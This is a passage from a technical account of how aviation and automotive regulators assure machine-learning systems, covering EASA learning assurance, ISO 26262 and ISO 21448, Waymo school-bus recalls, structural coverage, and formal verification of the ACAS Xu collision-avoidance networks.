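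The level C sign reader shows how data tracing can reveal missing data. Dmitriev and colleagues wrote requirements for images from three airports, in four kinds of weather and at four times of day, with three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. A tool recorded which requirements each image served and charted how many images covered each condition, so a lack of images in snow, for example, would be obvious immediately.

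The chart would not show that the data set had no images taken in snow at dusk in Boston from 15 metres away. The listed conditions have 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations, while the first network's data set had 500 images. A data set can fully cover a separate requirement for each condition even if most combinations have no images. It doesn't need to include every combination, but someone has to decide which ones matter because the chart doesn't identify them.

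The published requirements contain a larger gap. The three distance ranges run from 10 to 16 metres, but the system requirement, which the team carried over unchanged, calls for recognising any sign less than 75 metres away. These are demonstration figures. In a real project, a reviewer who traced the data requirements back to the system requirements should find the mismatch quickly and would have good reason to reject the data set. Downward tracing finds the same kind of omission in conventional software, so data tracing recovers part of the traceability lost by using a network.

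The other part is harder to recover. Developers can remove training images that trace to no requirement, just as they can remove such code in conventional software, but unintended behaviour can also come from images that do trace to one. If every training image of a red sign happened to have grass behind it, the network might learn to look for grass, even though every link in the record was correct.

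### Generalisation and robustness

EASA therefore adds objectives for the trained model's performance. One of them requires developers to quantify how far performance on new data could fall short of performance in testing. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, shows what a test set can contribute:

Pr(|E − Ê| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Here E is the network's true error rate in operation, Ê is its error rate on n test images, and ε is the margin. With 200 images, roughly the number used for the first sign reader, the true rate lies within about 10 percentage points of the measured one with 95% confidence. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.8 million images. With sharper formulas, fewer images are enough when errors are rare, but showing the low failure rates expected in aviation still takes a great many.

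The inequality also assumes that the test images are independent and drawn from the same mix of conditions the aircraft will meet. Simulated images of four airports do not meet this assumption for an aircraft that may land at hundreds. The strength of the generalisation claim therefore depends on the data requirements, and adding more images of unrepresentative airports would not strengthen it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants will typically combine extensive tests on varied data with theoretical analysis. EASA has also funded a research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of meeting the objective.

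Robustness objectives cover inputs at or beyond the edge of the expected conditions. Developers have to show how the model behaves with noise, small disturbances and bad weather, and what happens when the camera sees something outside the operational design domain. Developers of conventional software can choose such tests by reading the code, but developers of a neural network have to guess where its weak points are or search for them.

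EASA also asks for explanations. Engineers and investigators need enough insight into the model to justify its behaviour and find the causes of errors, and pilots need enough to use its output properly. One method is to map which parts of an image most influenced the model's answer. Where full insight is not achievable, EASA expects additional safety measures. That concession is realistic, and it means learning assurance does not fully replace the ability to read a program.

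### The draft standard for machine learning

An industry committee has been turning these ideas into a standard since 2019. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE International calls the same text ARP6983. In its annual report, EUROCAE (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind.

The standard treats a machine learning constituent as a single unit for assurance. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft to the FAA, defines a constituent as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. For the sign reader, it would include the network and the program that shrinks each camera image to 128 by 128 pixels. They belong together because a network trained on images shrunk in one way may perform worse on images shrunk in another, even if the network and the program each meet their own requirements.

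System engineers still use the existing aircraft development standard to decide what the machine-learning constituent must do, and programmers still use DO-178C to write the code that runs it. The new standard covers the work in between, where the chain of traceable requirements breaks. The committee presents it as filling a gap without changing the existing standards, much as DO-331 did.

But it changes what counts as acceptable. The presentation describes the approach as performance-based and equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A network that misreads a particular sign may still meet its requirement if its overall error rate stays below the agreed limit, whereas the same misreading in a conventional program is a defect that the developer must repair or justify leaving in.

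The committee has limited the first edition to models that are frozen, trained offline by supervised learning (from examples with marked answers), and used in systems that the hazard analysis places no higher than level C. Each limit supports the new kind of evidence. Freezing the model keeps its test results valid. Marked answers let the developer count errors, which is harder with a model that learned by trial and reward. The limit on criticality reduces the harm if the statistics are too optimistic. Aviation is therefore changing the rules and restricting the systems in the same document, and either step would be difficult to defend without the other.

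The ceiling at level C also indicates that the committee has limited confidence in learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its members, who include the regulators, had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. They would have no reason to stop at level C if they considered data tracing and generalisation estimates equal to the conventional evidence.

Agreement has been slow even within these limits. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. By late October, the target had moved to the end of the year, and EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft. It planned an analysis of reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and reward, for June 2027.

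### Europe's rules and America's cases

EASA has tried to settle the general rules before approving many systems. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, contains the learning assurance objectives described above, which EASA calls usable but not definitive and can apply to individual projects in the meantime. On 10 November 2025 it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* observes that the proposal introduces new, technology-neutral requirements rather than adapting existing regulations.

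The proposal covers systems that assist people (EASA's Level 1) and systems that work with them as a team (Level 2). These levels describe how people and machines divide the work and are separate from criticality levels A to E. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal is wider than the draft industry standard in that it includes unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in data without labelled answers. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards these area-specific requirements.

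EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, AI that follows explicit rules and logic, and Level 3, where a person may supervise remotely or not be present. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August, and its website still described the paper as a proposal in early December. The guidance is moving towards autonomous aircraft while the industry standard remains limited to level C. The two are compatible for some systems, such as one that flies a small drone over empty land, because an autonomous system can have low criticality. An airliner without a pilot, however, would need autonomous systems more critical than level C, which the standard does not cover.

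EASA explains in its conference paper that engineers may find it difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next. It also insists that AI cannot lower safety expectations. EASA is therefore committed to finding evidence as strong as traceability, but learning assurance has yet to provide such evidence above level C.

The FAA started from individual applications. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the FAA tells applicants to use existing processes except where these are clearly inadequate, and to begin with low-risk uses. When a project raises a new problem, the FAA and the applicant agree on a solution in a document called an issue paper.

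Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, took this approach with a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its training process to the FAA, and provided test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations. Although the network was only one part of a larger program, the FAA did not lower its demands.

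Bezzecchi and colleagues present the project as proof that existing processes can certify new algorithms. Cofer works for Collins. The example is also an easy one, because the function is at level D, where DO-178C does not require tracing into the design anyway. Collins should also be able to use the older algorithm to calculate a correct answer for almost any test input, which nobody can do for photographs of airport signs. The project shows that a regulator and an applicant can agree on new evidence without waiting for a new standard, but it gives little indication of what they would agree on at level C.

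The FAA and EASA also disagree about what to examine. The FAA is concerned that the draft standard focuses on the development process and includes too little about the finished model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of that model, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Applicants would then provide evidence that the model on the aircraft meets those requirements.

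Both emphases are defensible. DO-178C relies heavily on process because nobody can test software enough to establish very low failure rates, and the same is true of networks. But a disciplined process is convincing mainly when each step produces something a reviewer can read and judge. Careful training can still produce a model that has learned to look for grass, and only examining the model could reveal this. The FAA's measurements would help, although they too depend on someone's choice of test data. Applicants selling in both markets will probably need both kinds of evidence, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicate certification could make some products too expensive to develop.

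## Incomplete specifications: how car safety standards were changed

Airport signs follow published standards for colour, shape and lettering, so the engineers of the sign reader could at least write down what they wanted it to recognise. Engineers who build self-driving cars need to do the same for pedestrians, which TR 5469 gives as an example of a category that is hard to list in full. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argue that this may be impossible. "Pedestrian" is a human category, and they cite evidence that rules can only partly define such categories, so learning them also takes examples. For instance, a rule based on two legs and an upright posture would also include a shop-window dummy.

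The specification is therefore already missing when developers choose a neural network, and its absence is one reason they turned to training. Writing the code by hand would not supply it. Car makers and regulators had to decide what would count as assurance for a function that nobody can fully specify, and they have mostly changed the rules.

### ISO 26262 and the pedestrian detector

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, is the main safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles. Its criticality levels, called automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), run from A to D, with D the most demanding. For each level, the part on software grades development methods as highly recommended, recommended or neither. Salay and colleagues reviewed 75 of these methods, 34 of which apply to single units of software, and asked which would still work if the unit were a trained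 model.

Some techniques work unchanged, mostly because they involve only inputs and outputs. For instance, testers can still try values at the edge of the permitted range. They can also inject faults by breaking a network's connections or changing its weights at random. Other techniques need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which a programmer takes colleagues through the code step by step. A network contains nothing they could follow in that way. A few rules, such as the one against using a variable name for two purposes, have no meaning for a network.

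A year later, Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, put numbers on the problem. They asked how much of the standard's verification and testing would survive if engineers lacked either a specification or an implementation they could read. For each ASIL a, they calculated

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

where the sums run over all methods m of one type. R(m, a) is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at that level and 1 if it merely recommends it. C(m) is 1 if the method still works and 0 if it does not. These are the averages over the four levels:

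| Situation | Verification that survives | Testing that survives |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector has no complete specification, and people can't read how it works. Salay and Czarnecki did not score methods for software with both problems, but only methods that can still be used with both would count, so the figures could be at most 26% and 52%. The scores reflect how strongly the standard recommends each method, which may differ from how many mistakes the method finds.

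A more basic mismatch is that ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that sufficiently rigorous development will reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It does not centre on measuring how often the software is wrong, which is the main evidence a neural network's developer has. The training set cannot serve as the specification either, because it covers only the cases somebody collected, and good results on those cases show only that the training worked.

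Salay and colleagues argued that the standard could insist on conventional programming for functions that engineers can specify fully. For perception, it should drop its demand for a complete specification and ask for a partial one. Developers might state, for example, that a pedestrian is less than 9 feet tall, and use this to reject false detections. They would also have to specify the training data. At high ASILs they would need fault tolerance as well, such as two differently trained detectors, because Salay and colleagues doubted that better data alone could make errors rare enough.

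### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a source of harm that comes from malfunctioning behaviour. If a man carries a large mirror across the road and the car's network does not detect him, the car may hit him even though nothing has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. The camera and computer work, and the code does what its programmers intended.

ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality", covers this kind of harm. ISO published it in preliminary form in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. It separates failures, which ISO 26262 still covers, from insufficiencies. An insufficiency can be in the specification, if the designers never settled what the car should do in some situation, or in performance, if the sensors or algorithms cannot do the job well enough. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the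 assistance seems so good. This was one of the cases that had led Salay and colleagues to ask for a broader definition of hazard.

In May 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported what looks like an insufficiency in its software to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads Waymo's cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross.

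To organise the search for such problems, ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. The man with the mirror is at first an unknown, unsafe scenario. If he turns up on a test drive, the scenario becomes known, and the developer can add training images, fit another kind of sensor or narrow the operational design domain. If new tests then show that the car handles the scenario safely, it becomes known and safe. The developer must show that few unsafe scenarios remain, including those nobody has yet thought of.

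Developers can't list the unknown scenarios, but they can roughly estimate how common they are. Suppose a developer sorts n recorded encounters into types, and N₁ of the types occur exactly once. An estimate by the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing puts the share of future encounters that will belong to a new type at about N₁/n. With 100,000 encounters and 200 types seen only once, about one future encounter in 500 would be of a new type. The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides the types, and it assumes that future driving resembles past driving. It doesn't show which new types will be dangerous.

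This analysis concerns the vehicle as a whole. Salay and Czarnecki observed that the draft proposed types of limitations to look for and tests of the complete car, but had no requirements for developing the software itself. An engineer training a pedestrian detector could therefore learn from the draft what might go wrong on the road, but very little about how to build the detector.

### Data requirements and operating indicators

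ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, fills much of that gap. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers use it together with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. They derive safety requirements for the learned component from those for the vehicle, then manage the data through its own life cycle of requirements, design, collection, verification, validation and maintenance. They select, train and test the model in much the same steps as in EASA's learning assurance, and monitoring continues in service.

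The first of these steps is harder than it sounds. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed a software architect for driver-assistance systems whose target is 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, or one in 100 million hours. Over that time, a camera that takes ten images a second would record 3.6 trillion images. No detector is wrong that rarely, so engineers cannot apply the vehicle's target directly to the network. They have to work out which errors matter. Missing a pedestrian in one image does no harm if the network finds them in the next, but missing them for two seconds at close range may kill them. A useful requirement therefore limits consecutive misses. As with Pai's No Entry signs, engineers cannot treat those misses as independent.

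UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, meaning a finished argument that the product is safe, and an independent assessment of it. The standard includes long lists of hazards and pitfalls, and the developer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. It leaves the choice of technology and test methods open, so a developer can comply without a complete specification of what counts as a pedestrian, provided the safety case covers the consequences of not having one.

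It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. If the case relies on the claim that the car fails to detect a pedestrian at a crossing less than once in 100,000 encounters, the developer has to keep counting these failures after launch. If the rate is higher, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt, and the developer must fix the car or revise the argument.

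In conventional assurance, manufacturers try to finish the safety argument before the product goes on sale. Manufacturers who use indicators accept that part of the argument may be wrong and that driving on public roads will reveal the error. That is reasonable for scenarios nobody could have foreseen, but it means that some of the evidence comes from people on the street who did not agree to take part. The case before launch must still be strong enough to justify exposing them.

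### The UN regulation on automated driving

In many countries, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it, usually under technical regulations agreed at the United Nations. In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully automated driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum passed the same rules under two treaties, one from 1958 and one from 1998. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

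The version under the 1958 agreement, draft Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the member countries on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object.

UN rules for a conventional part such as a brake can set a maximum stopping distance from a given speed, and a test centre then checks that the car meets it. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the group drafting the new regulation on automated driving explained that it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must still test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that their simulations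 are credible. The car must also record safety-relevant data. Its driving has to match or exceed that of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

An approval authority will therefore judge an argument where it used to check a measurement, which is about as far as any regulator has gone towards abandoning complete specifications. But "competent human driver" is itself a human category and no easier to define than "pedestrian". Two authorities could disagree about the same safety case, and under the 1958 agreement a car approved by the more lenient one could be sold in the other's country. The forum has been preparing guidance on interpretation, which should narrow the differences. China is instead adding more detailed provisions to its national version.

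### Modular software and end-to-end networks

Engineers can specify more or less of the driving task depending on how they divide it. In modular software, a perception component turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. An end-to-end network does the whole task itself, learning from examples of driving to turn camera images into steering.

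Modular design confines the difficulty of defining a pedestrian to perception and prediction. The planning component can have an ordinary requirement, such as keeping at least 1.5 metres from everything listed as a pedestrian. Testers can feed it invented lists and check the path it returns, and engineers can add formal driving rules as a safeguard. With an end-to-end network, engineers can write requirements only for the whole car's behaviour.

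In 2017, Salay and colleagues advised that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end learning. The standard assumes a stable hierarchy of components that people can understand one at a time. A network may form something like components during training, but they can change arbitrarily when the developer retrains it on slightly different data. Salay and colleagues also warned that an end-to-end network sometimes needs exponentially more training examples. Large fleets now record driving every day, which somewhat weakens the objection about training examples but not the one about components.

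Tesla is the best-known advocate of end-to-end driving. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, argued that human judgement on the road is too hard to write down as rules. For example, a driver may have to choose between driving through a large puddle and briefly using the oncoming lane. In his view, the right choice depends on details that are lost when a perception system passes a list of objects to a separate planning system. Elluswamy added that engineers can still inspect an end-to-end network, because it can also output a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene or a description in words.

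Waymo described a mixed design in December 2025. Its components exchange learned signals and are trained together, as in an end-to-end network, but they also produce explicit descriptions of objects and road layouts, which Waymo uses to check planned paths and run simulations. In January 2026 the chip maker Nvidia presented a system that runs an end-to-end network alongside a conventional driving program, which acts as a safeguard.

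These positions are closer than their labels suggest, since all three companies train large networks and want something they can inspect. Assurance depends on whether the inspectable part determines how the car drives. If the planner works only from the object list, an engineer who finds a pedestrian missing from the list has found the cause of the accident. But if the list is a by-product, the car may hit a pedestrian who is on it, because the steering used other information.

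The UN regulation does not require any one of these designs. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls it "technology neutral". In practice, developers of end-to-end networks will have fewer intermediate results to put in a safety case, so the case must rely more on tests of the whole car and on its record in service, including comparisons with human crash rates.

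### Stopped school buses

US traffic law on school buses is exact enough to program in a line or two, unlike the earlier examples, which involve things nobody can define. When a bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, drivers must stop and stay stopped.

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, and then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In the United States no authority approves driving software before it goes on the road, so defect investigations and recalls serve much of the purpose that approval serves elsewhere.

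Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

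The recall largely fits what Bloomfield and Rushby call "system failure", which is harm from unexpected interactions among components that each work correctly. Under ISO 21448, it would probably count as an insufficient specification, since two sensible rules conflicted and the software did not reliably put the right one first. The remedy ranked staying stopped for the bus above getting out of its way. Even if both rules were exact, the car could still break the law, because it relied on a prediction to judge whether it was blocking the bus.

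Monitoring worked fairly well at first. Waymo found the earliest known case itself, on 22 September, although nobody had issued a ticket for it. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had new software by 17 November. A cause this specific would be harder to find in a single end-to-end network. In the meantime the fleet drove about two million miles a week, and Waymo knew of twelve citations related to the behaviour but no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that in December Waymo declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, saying it believed the fixes were sufficient.

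The incidents continued. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one from 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, and its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This was another failure of perception, this time by a person, and the new ranking of rules could not help because the rule applies only once the software or a person has correctly recognised the bus and its signals.

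People were driving five of the six vehicles that passed that bus, so ordinary drivers are a poor standard on that street. A regulator that requires a system to drive as well as a competent human, as the UN does, is asking for more than average driving. Waymo's safety board had considered how often people pass school buses illegally and still decided on a recall.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. Most incidents could fall in that later period even if the rate had dropped sharply, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period since then is much longer. Outsiders cannot work out the rate because NHTSA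 has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

Waymo replies that it has improved the cars' behaviour and received no citations since March. But a car is cited only if a police officer or bus camera records it and someone issues the ticket, so illegal passes can go uncounted. The number of illegal passes per thousand encounters with stopped school buses would be a better indicator, and Waymo's monitoring has already found cases nobody ticketed.

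## Exhaustive verification: test coverage and proof for neural networks

Even when a requirement is exact, like the law on stopped school buses, engineers still have to show that the software obeys it on inputs they haven't tested. For conventional code, they use structural coverage to judge whether they have tested enough. That measure is almost meaningless for a neural network, so researchers have turned to mathematical proof, which can cover every input in a region. Proof works best for networks whose inputs are a few instrument readings and is much less useful for networks that process images.

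### Coverage of a single decision

Suppose a conventional program guards the landing aid and withdraws its guidance whenever this decision is true:

(A and B) or C

A means the network's height estimate differs from the altimeter's by more than 50 feet, B means the altimeter reports no fault, and C means the pilot has pressed a cancel button.

DO-178C demands more coverage as the criticality level rises. At level C, the tests must run every statement, so one test that makes the decision true is enough here. At level B, the decision must also come out false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

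| Test | A | B | C | Withdraw guidance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C, and the outcome differs within each pair. If the programmer had forgotten the cancel button and written just "A and B", tests 1 and 2 would still pass and satisfy level B, but test 4 would fail. A decision with n conditions typically needs about n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 2ⁿ.

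Because developers write the tests from the requirements, code that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function.

### Why a network passes at once

The program that runs a neural network contains hardly any decisions for tests to cover. In a common design, each unit of the network adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. One line of code applies ReLU to every unit in turn. A single photograph produces positive totals in some units and negative totals in others, so one test exercises both outcomes of that line and satisfies even MC/DC, whether the network has been trained or still has random weights.

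In the slides *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace (2023) says that full structural coverage is too easy to reach and cannot reveal unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data. All of these depend on the weights, and structural coverage measures only the code.

Testers could instead treat each unit as a decision and check that the tests have switched it both on and off. This is harder to achieve, but it doesn't cover every combination of units, and 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. If no test has switched a unit on, the tester also can't tell from that what is missing, because the unit corresponds to no requirement. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) includes a different kind of coverage in its list of evidence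 for NASA, namely how well the data and the model's range of inputs cover the requirements.

### What a proof covers

A proof about a neural network f starts with a property, the claim that f(x) lies in a set of acceptable outputs Y for every input x in a region X. A verification tool searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time. A proof that none exists covers every input in the region, far more than anyone could test.

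Such a search can expose unintended behaviour that coverage misses, if someone thinks of the right property to check. Cofer describes how engineers used a tool called Marabou to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network and found that the aircraft did not turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance.

ReLU units make proof possible but computationally demanding. Each unit outputs its total if that total is positive and zero otherwise. Once the tool assumes which case applies to each unit, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula, which standard methods can check exactly. But n units can produce up to 2ⁿ such formulas.

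### A proof by hand

A network with one input and two units is enough to show how tools avoid most of these cases. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 0.6.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is too high because it combines the largest h₁, which needs x = 1, with the smallest h₂, which needs x to be 0.5 or less.

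The leading tools use a better form of bound propagation that keeps track of x by enclosing each unit between straight lines. Over this range, h₁ is never more than (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is never less than (2x − 1)/4. Therefore

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (2x − 1)/4 = 0.75

This is closer but still above 0.6, so the tool splits the problem into the two cases of the first unit. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and y cannot exceed 0. If x is positive, h₁ is exactly x, and the tool can now do better with a steeper line for the second unit, h₂ ≥ (2x − 1)/2:

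y ≤ x − (2x − 1)/2 = 0.5

Both halves satisfy the property, so one split completes the proof and the tool doesn't need to split the second unit. If the property had been that y never exceeds 0.4, the tool could have refuted it with x = 0.5, where y is 0.5.

Engineers call this alternation of bounding and splitting "branch and bound". Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, instead treats the network as a system of equations and searches for a counterexample with the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems. It splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to.

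### ACAS Xu: from a table to 45 networks

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that has since been the field's standard example. The system uses the distance, direction and heading of another aircraft, the speeds of both, the time until they lose vertical separation, and its previous advice. Every second it either reports that there is no conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

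The designers first built the system without machine learning, by calculating a score for each of the five options in a huge number of situations and storing the scores in a table. Even after they cut the table by a factor of 180, it covered 120 million situations and took up more than two gigabytes. A version under 120 megabytes would have suited existing avionics, and certifying new computers is slow and expensive. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore trained a 2.4-megabyte network to imitate the table.

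Running one large network took fifty times as long as looking up the table. The team replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of nine values for the time until loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories, so only one has to run in any situation. In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.45 in 10,000 with the networks and 1.47 in 10,000 with the table.

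The networks' agreement with the table varied more than these averages suggest. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the table's advice. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of situations where it listed no conflict, but in only 57% to 70% of those where it listed a turn. Part of this gap may come from a difference in table versions, since the tables in this comparison cover about 450 million situations.

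### The Reluplex proofs

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check networks with five inputs and six layers of 50 units. They wrote ten properties for these networks, including that the network will order a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved several of these properties, which no amount of simulation could have done. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

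Tools have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest that still includes ACAS Xu. The contest checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, for a total of 186 checks. Three tools settled all of them within the limit of about two minutes per check. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

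Someone still has to check that the properties are the right ones. Boniol and colleagues converted the table, without any loss, into binary decision diagrams, which store it as a compact graph of yes-or-no questions. They then checked the ten properties on the table itself and found that four were false for at least one of its five parts. The comparison with the Reluplex proofs is not exact, because two of the four properties originally concerned numerical scores, which the diagrams leave out, and the contest checks the other two on only one network each. But if a network satisfies a property that the table violates, either the property or the table is wrong, and a proof cannot show which.

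The diagrams also remove much of the original reason for using networks, because all five take up about 12 megabytes in total and reproduce the table's advice exactly. But they lack the scores, so they cannot yet handle encounters with several aircraft at once.

### Collisions in the closed loop

The Reluplex properties concern one piece of advice at a time, which engineers call open-loop behaviour. A collision depends on closed-loop behaviour, in which the aircraft turns, the situation changes, and the networks give new advice a second later. A network can give sensible advice in every situation the properties cover and still lead the aircraft into a collision.

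In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that this could not happen. They made the task as easy as they reasonably could by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that responds instantly to commands, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

Their method works backwards from collisions. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks gave only a finite number of answers. They defined a collision as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. For every possible collision, they calculated where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier, kept the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that led there, and repeated the step. If no such positions remained, that collision could not happen. If the steps reached positions where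 the aircraft were still out of range of each other, more than 60,760 feet apart, the system had failed to prevent the collision.

The search usually found a failure in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the failures on the original networks, without any rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, the drone was already moving clear of a faster aircraft behind it when the system turned it back into that aircraft's path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, probably because the angle to the intruder had just passed from −180 to 180 degrees. This is a tiny change in the intruder's actual direction, but it produces the largest possible jump in that input.

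The proof succeeded for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, a range around the speed of sound that is of little use to most operators. It covers only the version of the networks with rounded inputs, although a manufacturer could build the rounding into the product. The original networks, without rounding, could again cause a collision at 964 feet per second.

Random simulation would have made the networks look safer. In 150 million simulated encounters without vertical movement, the fastest drone to collide flew at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. Bak and Tran examined only the networks, which imitate an early prototype, so their result does not show whether the table has the same faults.

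### What current tools can verify

The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Bak and a colleague created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. These are some of the winner's results:

| Task of the network | Weights | Inputs | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
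|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Sorting small images into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Classifying small images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Recognising road signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
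| Classifying large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

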